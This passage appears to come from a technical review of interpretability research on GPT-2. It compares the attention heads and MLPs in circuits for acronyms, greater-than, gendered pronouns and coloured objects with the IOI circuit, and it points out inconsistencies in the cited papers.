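García-Carrasco and colleagues built their prompts from unrelated nouns so that the model was unlikely to have memorized the acronyms. They started with 6,775 common nouns and kept the 381 that GPT-2 splits into a capital letter (with the space before it) and the rest of the word, as when "Cane" becomes " C" and "ane". They also kept only acronyms that GPT-2 splits into three single letters, and left out X, Q and U because few nouns start with them. From these they generated 800 prompts with the same template, so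 each capital is at the same position in every prompt. Invented words gave the same results as real nouns.

The average logit difference over the three letters is 2.22. On a prompt with that difference, the right letter is about nine times as probable as the best wrong letter. The paper converts 2.22 to a "probability difference" of about 90.2%, which is actually the right letter's share of the two letters' combined probability.

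To find the circuit, the team changed the prompt in three ways and patched the resulting activations into the original run. The table shows the changes for the third letter, where the answer is L.

| Change | Prompt | Where the team patched single heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Cane Knee Lender (CK | – |
| Current word | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK | whole head output |
| Previous words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK | at " L" and at the last token |
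| Previous letters | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ | not reported |

### The eight heads

Changing the current word had the largest effect. In the early layers, this effect comes from the residual stream at " L". From layer 8 onwards it comes from the last token, so some component must carry the letter there. The team patched heads one at a time and identified four, 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, which they called letter mover heads. Head 8.11 attends from the last token mostly to the capital that comes next. The other three have noisier attention patterns but still attend more to the correct capital than to the other two. Heads 9.9 and 10.10 also attend strongly to "nee", the rest of the previous word.

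Changing the previous words had a much smaller effect, and none on the first letter, which has no previous words. The team found that information about " K" moves to " L" in the early layers and from there to the last token. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11, which are all previous-token heads or fuzzy versions of one, perform the first move. A head that looks back one token from " L" would find "nee", not " K", so the letter K would need two steps to reach " L". The paper doesn't trace these steps separately. The effects plotted for these heads are around 0.1 of a logit, compared with up to about 2 for the letter movers.

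Head 5.8 performs the second move, together with 8.11 and 10.10. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to "nee" and " L" and read the information that the previous-token heads wrote there. Two of the letter movers therefore also help carry information about the previous word.

The model also has an easier way to find its place, because the prompt ends with the last letter it wrote. Changing the previous letters lowered the score more than changing the previous words did. The team concluded that the letter movers get the same information by two routes, directly from the last letter and more weakly through the previous-token heads.

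The team then tested the circuit by replacing every head outside it with that head's average output over the dataset. With all heads replaced, the logit difference was negative. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised it from about −1 to 2 for the third letter, and restoring all eight circuit heads returned it to the full model's level or slightly above. This test is fairly easy to pass because all the prompts share a template, so the averaged outputs can still supply information that depends only on position.

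Fewer than eight heads may be enough. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) automatically pruned the model to predict only the third letter. The method works backwards from the last layer and permanently replaces a component with its average output if this barely changes the predictions. When all the MLPs were kept, two heads were enough for 99.9% accuracy, compared with about 91% for the full model. Averaged over five runs, 1.6 of the two heads were on the original list of eight, so the method sometimes kept a head that the manual search had not found.

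The pruning results also complicate the earlier finding that MLPs don't matter for this task. When the method could prune MLPs too, accuracy fell to about 79%. Both results can be right, since an MLP may carry no information about which letter comes next but still do processing that the heads rely on.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked whether the roles assigned to the eight heads reflect what the heads do. They swapped the QK weights of two heads, then separately their OV weights, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should change the predictions little. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups. The three published groups scored 0.16, compared with −0.18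 for random groups. This only modestly supports the published roles, and the best grouping that a language model proposed scored higher, at 0.30.

### What the letter movers copy, and how they find it

To check what the letter movers write, García-Carrasco and colleagues computed the scores that each head would produce if it attended only to a single letter:

$$\text{scores}(x) = e_x\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

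Here $e_x$ is the embedding of the letter $x$, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output weights, and $W_U$ converts the result into a score for each token. If a head copies letters, each letter should raise its own score most, so a grid of the scores should show a diagonal line.

For 8.11 alone, the diagonal was faint. It became clear when the team added the scores of all four letter movers, but only for input letters preceded by a space, as the capitals in the task are. A sum can't show that each head copies letters, so the weights are weaker evidence for 9.9 or 10.10 individually than the copy scores that Wang and colleagues calculated for single name movers. There is better direct evidence for 8.11, because the more it attends to a capital, the more it raises that letter's score.

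The same heads also work when the capital isn't a separate token. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) used words that are single tokens, such as " Amp", and looked only at the third letter. Changing the third word again identified heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9. These heads can't simply copy a token, as name movers do in IOI, because " Amp" has to become "A".

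The team then searched for third words that made the model fail. Words beginning with A or S were heavily overrepresented among the failures, and head 10.10 contributed most to the errors by pushing the model towards Q. Because the search selected for failures, these words are weak evidence of how 10.10 normally behaves, but they show that it doesn't reliably copy every letter.

A letter mover also has to attend to the right capital, and for the first letter there is no earlier acronym letter to guide it. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested the obvious cue, the positional embedding, which is a vector that the model adds to each token to mark its position. When they swapped the positional embeddings of the first and third capitals, the letter movers' attention hardly changed.

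They then tested a less obvious cue, which is how much attention each capital pays to the marker at the very start of the text. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so tokens further along have more to attend to and generally give the marker less. A later head could use this to estimate how far along a token is. The test had three steps:

1. For one head at a time, swap the attention that the first and third capitals pay to the marker, and measure the change in the score.
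2. Select the heads for which the swap lowered the score by at least 1%.
3. Make the swap in all of those heads at once, and see where the letter movers attend.

The swap clearly changed where head 8.11 attends, especially for the first letter. When the team also swapped the positional embeddings, the model's average prediction for the first letter changed to the initial of the third word. Swapping capitals only one word apart had little effect, probably because their attention to the marker is too similar.

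The patching experiments can't detect this cue because it is the same in every prompt, so the heads that supply it may be outside the list of eight. For some other heads, the swap raised the score. The team suggested that these resemble the negative name movers in IOI, but left this for future work. Neither of the IOI circuit's negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, is on the acronym list.

### The five heads shared with IOI

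Five of the eight heads are also on the 26-head IOI list. Eight heads chosen at random would include one or two from that list on average.

| Head | In IOI | In acronyms | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | letter mover | kept |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | letter mover | same operation, but active in the intact model |
| 2.2, 4.11 | previous-token heads, acting at "went" | previous-token heads, acting at the current capital | kept, but other heads use the result |
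| 5.8 | fuzzy induction head, acting at the second "John" | carries information to the last token | changed |

Head 9.9 is the clearest match. In both tasks it attends from the last token to the answer and helps raise the answer's logit, though less cleanly for acronyms. In the attention plots, 9.9 puts at most about a tenth of its attention on any one capital, while 8.11 puts about half on the correct one.

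Head 10.10 does a similar job in both tasks, but it is only a backup in IOI, whereas it is one of the main heads in the acronym task even with no heads removed. This fits the account by Ahmad and colleagues, in which the name movers suppress the backup heads in IOI. The acronym study did not test whether 10.10 contributes more when 9.9 is removed, which would have helped show whether the two heads have the same relationship in both tasks.

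The previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 also do the same thing in both tasks, attaching information about one token to the next. In IOI, the induction heads use this information to locate the first "John". In acronyms, the previous-token heads mark " L" as following "Knee", which helps the letter movers continue from the right place. These two heads matter much less for acronyms than 9.9 or 10.10 does, so they are weaker evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

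Head 5.8 changes most between the two tasks. In IOI, it acts at the second "John" and affects the final answer through the S-inhibition heads. In the acronym task, it acts at the last token, and the list includes no S-inhibition heads to receive its output.

Even so, the change may be smaller than the labels suggest. When the last token is "K", the earlier K is the start of "Knee", and an induction head would attend to the token after it, "nee". This is one of the two tokens 5.8 attends to, so the head could be doing a loose form of induction that ignores the space before the letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues don't make this connection. Patching 5.8 with outputs from prompts with different previous letters would help test this idea.

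Both circuits copy the answer from earlier in the text, but they mostly use different heads to do it. The acronym circuit lacks two of the three main name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, and the IOI circuit lacks 8.11, the most important letter mover.

One head can plausibly serve both tasks. Elhelo and Geva (*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, 2024) used only model weights to score heads on 20 operations, including copying names and turning a word into its first letter. In the six models they studied, all larger than GPT-2 small, heads often performed several operations, and each head tended to perform more in the smaller models.

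### Why no inhibition heads appear

None of the four S-inhibition heads or the three duplicate-token heads is on the acronym list. In IOI, these heads help the model reject the repeated name. Repetition is much less useful for acronyms, where following the order of the words always gives the right letter. Before the first letter, the model has not written any letters to reject. Before the second, rejecting C still leaves both K and L. Rejecting the used letters leaves a single candidate only for the third letter, and even then it would give the wrong answer for an acronym that repeats a letter, such as CKC.

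Duplicate-token heads match identical tokens, so they may also have nothing to match here. The capital in "Cane" is the token " C", with a leading space, while the letter in the acronym is "C", without one.

The experiments could still have missed a smaller role for these heads. Changing the current word leaves C, K and the words they came from unchanged, so it could not reveal a head that makes the letter movers avoid those two letters.

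Changing the previous words was a better test. In "The Ego Icy Lender (CK", the letters C and K no longer match any earlier capital, so a head that marks letters as already used should behave differently. The team patched single heads at the last token, where S-inhibition heads act in IOI, and found that 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 mattered most. This is evidence against a large role for the S-inhibition heads, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because the paper gives no cut-off for including a head. The team patched single heads only at the current capital and the last token, so the test could also have missed a duplicate-token head that acts at the "C" in "(CK".

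Changing the previous letters to "BJ" breaks the same matches and had a larger effect on the score, so this experiment offered the best chance of finding inhibition heads. But the team reported it only for the whole residual stream, which combines the output of every head, so the result can't show whether S-inhibition heads contributed.

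## Greater-than: a task with little overlap

Unlike IOI and acronyms, greater-than can't be solved by copying alone. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32, and the prompt contains no such number. The model can copy 32, but it must also compute which numbers are larger.

Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts from this template, with 120 nouns for things that last, such as "siege" and "marriage", and 768 start years. They left out some years because of how GPT-2 splits text. For example, 1700 is a single token, so the model would never normally receive "17" followed by "00". They also left out the first and last usable year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one valid and one invalid answer.

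Their main score is the probability difference. If $YY$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit year $y$, it is

$$\sum_{y>YY} p_y - \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score, so the team also measured how sharply the probabilities rise at the start year, using $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$. This averaged 0.060, which shows that the model's answer depends on the start year. GPT-2 small's most probable continuation was always valid. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because GPT-2 has learned roughly how long such events last.

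### Heads that carry the year and MLPs that compare it

The team path patched from prompts whose start year ends in 01. A component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, including wrong answers such as 20. The five components with a clear direct effect on the logits were head 9.1 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11.

An MLP can't read earlier positions, so some heads must bring "32" to the end of the prompt. Patching paths into the MLPs identified these heads. MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. An appendix traces the circuit further back, to the position of "32" itself, and adds three heads from the first layer and four early MLPs.

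| Components | Act at | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and MLPs 0–3 | "32" | build up the representation of the start year |
| Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 | final "17" | attend to "32" and copy it to the end |
| MLP 8 | final "17" | passes information about the year mostly to later MLPs |
| MLPs 9 and 10 | final "17" | raise the scores of the years above 32 |
| MLP 11 | final "17" | raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years |

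The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a head's output directly into token scores, to find out what the seven later heads write. The start year scored higher than any other token in the vocabulary. These heads therefore copy a number much as name movers copy a name, except that the number they copy is not a valid answer.

The MLPs then turn the copied number into a range of valid ones. Patching MLP 10's direct path to the logits lowered the score by 56%, compared with 16% for its path through MLP 11. MLP 8 shows the opposite pattern, with a 14% drop for the direct path and 39% for the paths through later MLPs. MLP 9 is in between, with drops of 28% and 32%.

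No single neuron in MLP 10 can compute greater-than, because each one favours a fixed set of output years and the start year changes only how strongly it does so. Most of the layer's 3,072 neurons could be patched with almost no effect, but the outputs of the ten most important ones add up to a rough version of the right pattern. Summing the outputs of the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper version.

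It is less clear how the MLPs read the start year. When the team reduced the outputs of a relevant head to two dimensions, the start years lined up in order, which could help an MLP compare them. But removing the dimensions found this way hardly affected the model's performance. Even removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs only lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

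Later work supports the role of head 9.1. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) analysed the same task with transcoders, which approximate an MLP using features that are easier to interpret. The features in MLP 10 that varied most between prompts got their strongest prompt-dependent input through head 9.1, from features in early layers that respond to two-digit numbers.

### How well the circuit explains the task

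Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving the model the normal prompt only along the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt everywhere else. The version with seven heads and MLPs 8 to 11 scored 72.7%. They report this as 89.5% of the full model's score, although the rounded figures give 89.0%. The longer version, which includes the early components, scored 71.5%.

They also did the reverse, giving the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the normal one. The score fell to −36.6%, so the model now favoured invalid years. The rest of the model can't correct the circuit's mistake. It may still contain some relevant information, though, because the patched circuit was pushing the output towards invalid years and could have outweighed it.

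Two other teams got similar results with their own versions of the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) rebuilt the circuit with 262 connections, and this version scored 72% on a sample where the full model scored 84%. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) kept all the MLPs and eight heads, and recovered 98.9% of the performance lost by ablating every head. Seven of those heads are the later heads in the table. Hanna and colleagues found the eighth, 6.1, only when they used a different kind of prompt.

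### Other prompts that use the circuit

A circuit found with one template might apply only to that template, so the team measured how much of the model's performance the original circuit could recover on other prompts.

| Prompt | What the model does | Performance recovered by the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | correctly predicts a later year | 98.8% |
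| A price range in dollars, from 17YY to 17… | correctly predicts a higher price | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | correctly predicts a higher number | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | wrongly predicts a later year | over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | wrongly predicts a higher number | over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | repeats YY | not given; the model uses other heads and MLPs |

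For the list of years, the model also used MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these to the circuit raised recovery to 90.3%.

In the two cases where the model wrongly predicts higher numbers, it runs the same circuit as when a higher number is correct. Finding that a new task reuses a circuit therefore doesn't show that the circuit helps. Hanna and colleagues think the mechanism is somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability. For example, the heads may fetch the start year while the MLPs look up memorized facts about which years come later.

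Some of these components also help the model continue sequences. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied lists of numerals, number words and months in GPT-2 small. Unlike greater-than, these tasks have only one right answer, but removing head 9.1 from the circuit still lowered performance by 28% to 43%, depending on the task. At the last token, this head attends strongly to the most recent item in the sequence, much as it attends to the start year in greater-than. Removing head 0.1 lowered performance by 44% to 79%. Head 7.11, which was also needed for the list of years, was important in all three tasks.

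Greater-than therefore shares components with other tasks about ordered items. This makes it a fair test of whether IOI heads appear even in a task that seems unrelated to IOI.

### Checking the "no overlap" statement

Merullo and colleagues use greater-than to argue that the large overlap between IOI and coloured objects isn't trivial. If any two circuits shared many heads, the overlap would not be very informative about those two tasks. In a footnote, they write that greater-than and IOI in GPT-2 small have "essentially no overlap in specific behaviors and heads". They similarly write in an appendix that preliminary work found "virtually no overlap".

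In the published lists, heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among both the seven later heads in the greater-than circuit and the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Including greater-than's early components adds head 0.1, so three of its ten heads are shared with IOI. Another greater-than head, 8.11, is the main letter mover in the acronym circuit.

| Head | In greater-than | In the other task |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5, 6.9 | attend from the final "17" to "32" and help copy it | IOI: attend from the second "John" to "went" and pass on where the first "John" was |
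| 0.1 | acts at "32"; exact job unknown | IOI: attends from the second "John" to the first |
| 8.11 | attends from the final "17" to "32" and copies it | acronyms: attends from the last token to the next capital and copies it |

Sharing two heads out of seven is unremarkable, since seven heads drawn at random would include one or two from the IOI list on average. The function of the shared heads is more informative, because they are the two IOI induction heads with clear attention patterns and the greater-than prompt is well suited to induction. The final "17" repeats the "17" of the start year, which is followed by "32". An ordinary induction head would attend to "32" and raise its score.

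This matches what Hanna and colleagues found, although they don't call any of the heads induction heads. Their attention plots show only two heads, neither of them 5.5 or 6.9, so the evidence for each of these is thinner than for some of the others. However, Wang and colleagues tested their two induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raised that token's score, as greater-than would require.

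Greater-than therefore seems to use these heads in the usual way, unlike IOI. The heads follow the same attention rule in both tasks, but later components use different information from their output. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads use the output to locate the first "John", and the word "went" is irrelevant to the answer. In greater-than, MLP 8 depends on the identity of the token, 32.

The overlap may be larger than the lists show. The induction heads in IOI rely on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. Neither is in the greater-than circuit, but the experiment was unlikely to find them because the 01 prompts leave the first "17" unchanged. Changing that "17" could show whether these heads contribute.

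Head 0.1 is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. In IOI it matches a repeated name, but in greater-than it acts at "32", which normally has no earlier copy to match. Hanna and colleagues found that it influences the later heads and several early MLPs, but they did not work out what it contributes. It could be doing some general processing of the current token that many tasks need, which would also fit its large effect on sequences.

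The greater-than and IOI circuits may also overlap outside the attention heads. The greater-than circuit includes MLP 0, and Wang and colleagues found that this was the only MLP whose removal on its own seriously harmed IOI performance. It's unknown whether MLP 0 plays the same role in both tasks.

The main text of the greater-than paper lists heads 7.10 and 8.11, but two figure captions list 7.11 and 8.10. The overlap with acronyms depends on which pair is correct, because 8.11 is the acronym head, while 8.10 is an S-inhibition head in IOI. The captions are probably wrong, since other figures in the paper use 7.10 and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery* also lists 7.10 and 8.11.

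The statement about heads is therefore wrong if taken literally, though it is closer to the truth about behaviours. None of the name movers, backup heads, negative name movers or S-inhibition heads from IOI is in the greater-than circuit, and IOI has no known counterpart to the MLPs that compare years. The clearest shared behaviour is induction, which is useful in almost any repetitive text.

### The same task in GPT-2 medium

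Merullo and colleagues also traced greater-than in GPT-2 medium, using 200 prompts and the same probability difference. Head 9.9 in this model is a different head from the name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small.

The circuit has nine heads and nine MLPs. Heads 5.8, 6.1 and 6.15 feed six later heads (7.2, 9.9, 11.1, 11.5, 13.12 and 14.14) and MLPs 14 and 15. These feed MLPs 17 to 23. As in GPT-2 small, heads attend from the final "17" to the last two digits of the start year, and the MLPs do most of the comparison. The team didn't report how well the circuit performs the task on its own.

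| Compared with | Shared components | Share of the greater-than circuit |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 | 3 of 18 (16.7%) |
| Coloured objects | the same three, plus mover head 14.14 | 4 of 18 (22.2%) |

Merullo and colleagues attribute the shared induction heads to the repeated token in the prompt. This seems right, so these heads are poor evidence of a deeper connection between the tasks. Head 14.14 is more interesting because it is a mover head. In coloured objects it copies a colour that can be the answer, while in greater-than it attends to the start year, which the MLPs then compare with other numbers.

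The percentages are low partly because half of the greater-than circuit's 18 components are MLPs, which the other two circuits leave out. These percentages therefore can't be compared with the 78% of heads that IOI and coloured objects share. Greater-than shares three of its nine heads with IOI and four with coloured objects.

The figure for IOI may also be one too low. In their appendix on IOI, Merullo and colleagues list 14.14 among the mover heads with the largest effect on the logits, but they don't count it as shared with greater-than. If it belongs in the IOI circuit, greater-than shares the same four heads with both tasks.

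## Gendered pronouns: a preliminary circuit

After "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", GPT-2 small should continue with "she". As in the greater-than task, the answer isn't in the prompt. Copying "Sarah" would give the wrong word, so the model has to use what it learned in training, that Sarah is usually a woman's name.

Mathwin and colleagues studied this task at a weekend hackathon and published their results in a 2023 report, *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*. They used an early version of ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a program that searches for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that introduced ACDC, reruns the task on their 100 prompts and describes what the main heads do.

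### What the search could find

The contrast prompts replace the name with a phrase that has no gender, as in "That person is a really great friend, isn't". ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from the contrast prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change. It removes the connection for good if

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

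Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the circuit so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that connection. $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The threshold $\tau$ was 0.05 in the rerun. The program treated each head's queries, keys and values separately. It also treated the main token positions separately, so the result shows where in the sentence a component acts.

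The KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, not just "he" and "she". The contrast prompts also contain no name, so the search can pick up components that detect a named person or predict that a pronoun comes next, even if they have nothing to do with gender. Neel Nanda, who judged the hackathon, guessed that a significant part of the circuit does these more general tasks. He would have used a name of the opposite gender as the contrast, which would have kept those tasks the same in both prompts.

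*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a similar prediction into parts. To continue "The princess lost" with "her", a model has to predict a possessive pronoun, retain the word "princess" and encode the fact that princesses are usually female. The two largest contributions to "her" came through different pathways.

Mathwin and colleagues' circuit recovered 65% of the full model's performance using 5% of the model's head-position pairs, each of which is one head at one token position. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it is, because most words in the sentence probably don't matter and every pair at those positions drops out automatically. The team also found a smaller circuit, and another that outperformed the full model despite being smaller than it. The threshold therefore affects which components count as part of the circuit. The rerun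 has no figure for the share of performance recovered.

### From the name to "is" to the pronoun

The text of the rerun names five heads, and the complete circuit appears only in a graph. These five heads are confirmed, but they are not a full list like the one for IOI.

| Head | Acts at | Attends to | Claimed job | On the IOI list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | "Sarah" | "Sarah" | processes the name, together with MLP 0 | no |
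| 4.3, 6.0 | "is" | "Sarah" | bring information about the name to "is" | no |
| 9.7 | last token | "is" | helps produce the pronoun | yes, as a backup name mover |
| 10.9 | last token | "is" | helps produce the pronoun | no |

Much of the computation between these steps happens in MLPs, which matter more here than in IOI. The important MLPs at the name are 3 and 5. Of the two heads that read the name, only 6.0 can read MLP 5's output, because 4.3 runs before MLP 5. At "is", MLP 7 has more incoming connections than any other component in the graph. At the end of the prompt, MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effects on the output, larger than any head's.

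The information about Sarah therefore passes through "is", a word with no gender, before it reaches the end of the prompt. The ACDC paper calls this early evidence of a "summarization motif", in which a model gathers information about earlier text at a neutral token and reads it from there. A method that only measures which input words matter would have missed this intermediate step, because "is" is the same in every prompt.

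Mathwin and colleagues checked this account by confirming that the heads have these attention patterns when the model runs normally, and by using path patching to test the route through "is".

The attention patterns are weaker evidence for heads 4.3 and 6.0 than they seem. The name comes immediately before "is", so a head that attends to the subject of the sentence and a head that attends to the previous token would produce the same pattern. Prompts with a few words between the name and the verb would distinguish these heads.

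Head 0.4 may also have a more general role than the table suggests. It is in the first layer and attends to the current token, so, like an MLP, it works on a single position. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) found 0.4 among the heads that matter in every version of a task where the model chooses between "walks" and "walk" after subjects such as "Alice". This would make sense if 0.4 prepares names or subjects for many purposes. But the evidence is weak, because the paper's basic circuit chose the right verb form only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

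### Copying a name versus reading its gender

The copy score, which Wang and colleagues used to confirm that name movers copy names, would be of little use for studying the pronoun heads. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is", and if they copied that token, the model would follow "isn't" with "is". They depend instead on the information that earlier components have added to the residual stream at "is".

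The form this information takes is less clear. The MLPs at the name may have already looked up the gender, so that the later heads only move it. Alternatively, the heads may carry something closer to the name itself, which MLPs 10 and 11 then convert into a pronoun. That would resemble the division of labour in greater-than. Both could be true, since a representation of "Sarah" can include her gender along with other information about the name.

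The published evidence doesn't distinguish between these, because it consists of attention patterns and path patching, which don't show what a head writes. A version of the copy score could help. It would convert the output of 9.7 or 10.9 alone into token scores and check whether "she" scores higher than "he" for women's names and lower for men's. If so, the head would already be carrying gender in a form that the output layer can use.

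### The single head shared with IOI

Only one of the five named heads, 9.7, is on the IOI list. Five heads drawn at random from GPT-2 small would include about one from that list, so the overlap is no greater than expected by chance.

The case for a shared function is also weak. In IOI, head 9.7 is one of the less typical backup heads. It attends to the second "John", and its effect on that name's score is unclear. In the pronoun task, it attends to "is" and helps produce the right answer even when no heads are removed.

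One possible similarity is that earlier heads write information about the subject at both of these positions. In IOI they mark the second "John" as a repeat and record where the first one was, while in the pronoun task they move information about Sarah to "is". Head 9.7 could have the general role of reading this kind of information. However, two attention patterns are weak evidence for this, and nobody seems to have compared what the head writes in the two tasks.

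The absence of other IOI heads is also weak evidence that they play no role in the task. In the ACDC paper, the main circuit the program found for IOI had only nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' list of 26. Lowering the threshold added many less important heads but still left out the negative name movers. Removing a head that works against the right answer can bring the circuit's predictions closer to the full model's, so the search may discard it.

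ACDC has similar trouble with backup heads. The ACDC paper tested it on a toy model in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC removed one head and kept the other, because removing the first didn't change the output while the second was still there. If the pronoun task has backup heads, as IOI does, ACDC would probably miss some of them.

The pronoun circuit is therefore some evidence that head 9.7 takes part in a second task, and that information about the subject passes through "is". Its overlap with the IOI circuit can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage, because the IOI heads come from a detailed manual search and the pronoun list is five heads named from an automated one. The pronoun circuit also doesn't rule out a role for the name movers or S-inhibition heads in choosing pronouns.

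### Three searches for gender bias

A separate line of work looks for the components that make GPT-2 small choose stereotyped pronouns. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "The nurse said that", which the model tends to continue with "she". For contrast, they replaced the profession with a word of the opposite gender, here "man". Both prompts lead to a pronoun, so this contrast isolates gender better than one with "That person".

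The dataset has 5,083 sentences, built from 17 templates and 299 professions. The team searched it with three methods:

- **Causal mediation analysis** patches one head at a time. The score $b$ is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one, and a head's effect is the average of $b_{\text{patched}}/b_{\text{original}} - 1$. The team kept the ten heads with the largest effects.
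- **ACDC** removes connections as before, but here the score was the difference in probability between the two pronouns instead of the KL divergence.
- **DiffMask+**, the team's own method, learns which heads to patch together. It looks for a small set that changes the pronoun as much as possible and the model's other predictions as little as possible. The team again kept ten heads.

Five heads were in the top ten for all three methods. Random selection would produce fewer than one shared head on average, even if it were limited to the last four layers, where most of the selected heads are. The first two methods had more heads in common with each other, while four of the DiffMask+ heads were not selected by either of the others. Chintam and colleagues think this may be because only DiffMask+ is designed to leave the other predictions unchanged.

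This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on the search method, at least for half of the heads. But all three methods used the same sentences, so their agreement doesn't show whether the result would hold for other prompts. Vig and colleagues had earlier used sentences with two people and a pronoun that could refer to either, and found gender-bias heads mostly in GPT-2's middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset explains the difference.

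They also tested whether the heads could help reduce bias. They retrained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, then measured how often the model preferred the more stereotypical of two sentences. On the CrowS-Pairs benchmark, this rate fell from 58% to 55% for the DiffMask+ heads, while retraining ten random heads made no difference. On WinoBias, retraining the selected heads helped only slightly, and retraining the last four attention layers in full worked better.

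The tables give identical scores on every measure for the heads from causal mediation analysis and the heads from ACDC. This looks wrong, because the overlap counts imply that the two sets differ by at least one head, and separately trained models would be unlikely to match so exactly. One row may be a copy of the other.

These heads are harder to compare with the pronoun circuit because Chintam and colleagues mark them on a plot and don't list them by number in the text. It is therefore unclear whether 9.7 or 10.9 is among them, though both are in the right part of the model. The other three heads in the pronoun circuit were unlikely to appear, because the team patched only the last position and those heads act earlier in the sentence.

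Even a full list might not match, because one task uses names and the other uses professions. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which tests a newer method for finding circuits, also uses professions, so results for "gendered pronouns" in GPT-2 often concern job stereotypes rather than names.

There is some evidence that this difference matters. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) traced circuits for several gender tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, including prompts close to Mathwin and colleagues' ("Mary is nice, isn't"). They then measured how well each task's circuit performed the other tasks. Circuits found with names transferred worst, and circuits found with words such as "sister" transferred best. They suspect that the second group did well because its subjects were more varied.

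Stereotypes and factual gender were harder to separate. One circuit found with stereotyped subjects fully recovered the model's performance on a task where a pronoun gave the gender. If GPT-2 small is similar, the heads Chintam and colleagues identified may handle gender in general, while some components of the pronoun circuit may be specific to names.

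## Coloured objects in GPT-2 medium: 25 shared heads and an intervention

The overlap with IOI is much larger for coloured objects. Merullo and colleagues traced both tasks in GPT-2 medium and counted 25 of 32 heads (78%) shared between the two circuits.

A coloured-objects prompt contains a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by the question "What color is the pencil?" The model should answer "Blue". The team adapted the task from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. They used 17 household objects and eight colours, and no list repeats an object or colour. Each prompt begins with another question of the same kind and its answer, to show the model the expected format.

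The team used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did too poorly on the coloured objects task to study, but even the larger model got only 496 of 1,000 prompts right. Its answer was always one of the three colours in the list, so all its errors came from picking the wrong one. Picking one of the three at random would get about 333 right.

### Finding the IOI circuit again

Head labels from GPT-2 small mean nothing in GPT-2 medium, so Merullo and colleagues first had to find the IOI circuit in the larger model. They worked backwards from the output in three rounds of path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done:

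1. Paths to the logits revealed a large set of mover heads, including 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4 and 19.15.
2. Paths to the queries of these movers revealed three inhibition heads. The team tried different subsets of movers as the receiver, and the choice made no noticeable difference.
3. Paths to the values of the inhibition heads revealed duplicate-token and induction heads.

To check the heads from the third round, the team ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens. The most important heads had strong duplicate-token or induction patterns there too. The process is therefore much the same as in GPT-2 small.

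The paper's main text lists the three inhibition heads as 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13, but its appendix on path patching gives the last one as 13.14. The plots of individual heads also use 13.13, so 13.14 is probably the mistake, but anyone reusing the list should check both heads in the model.

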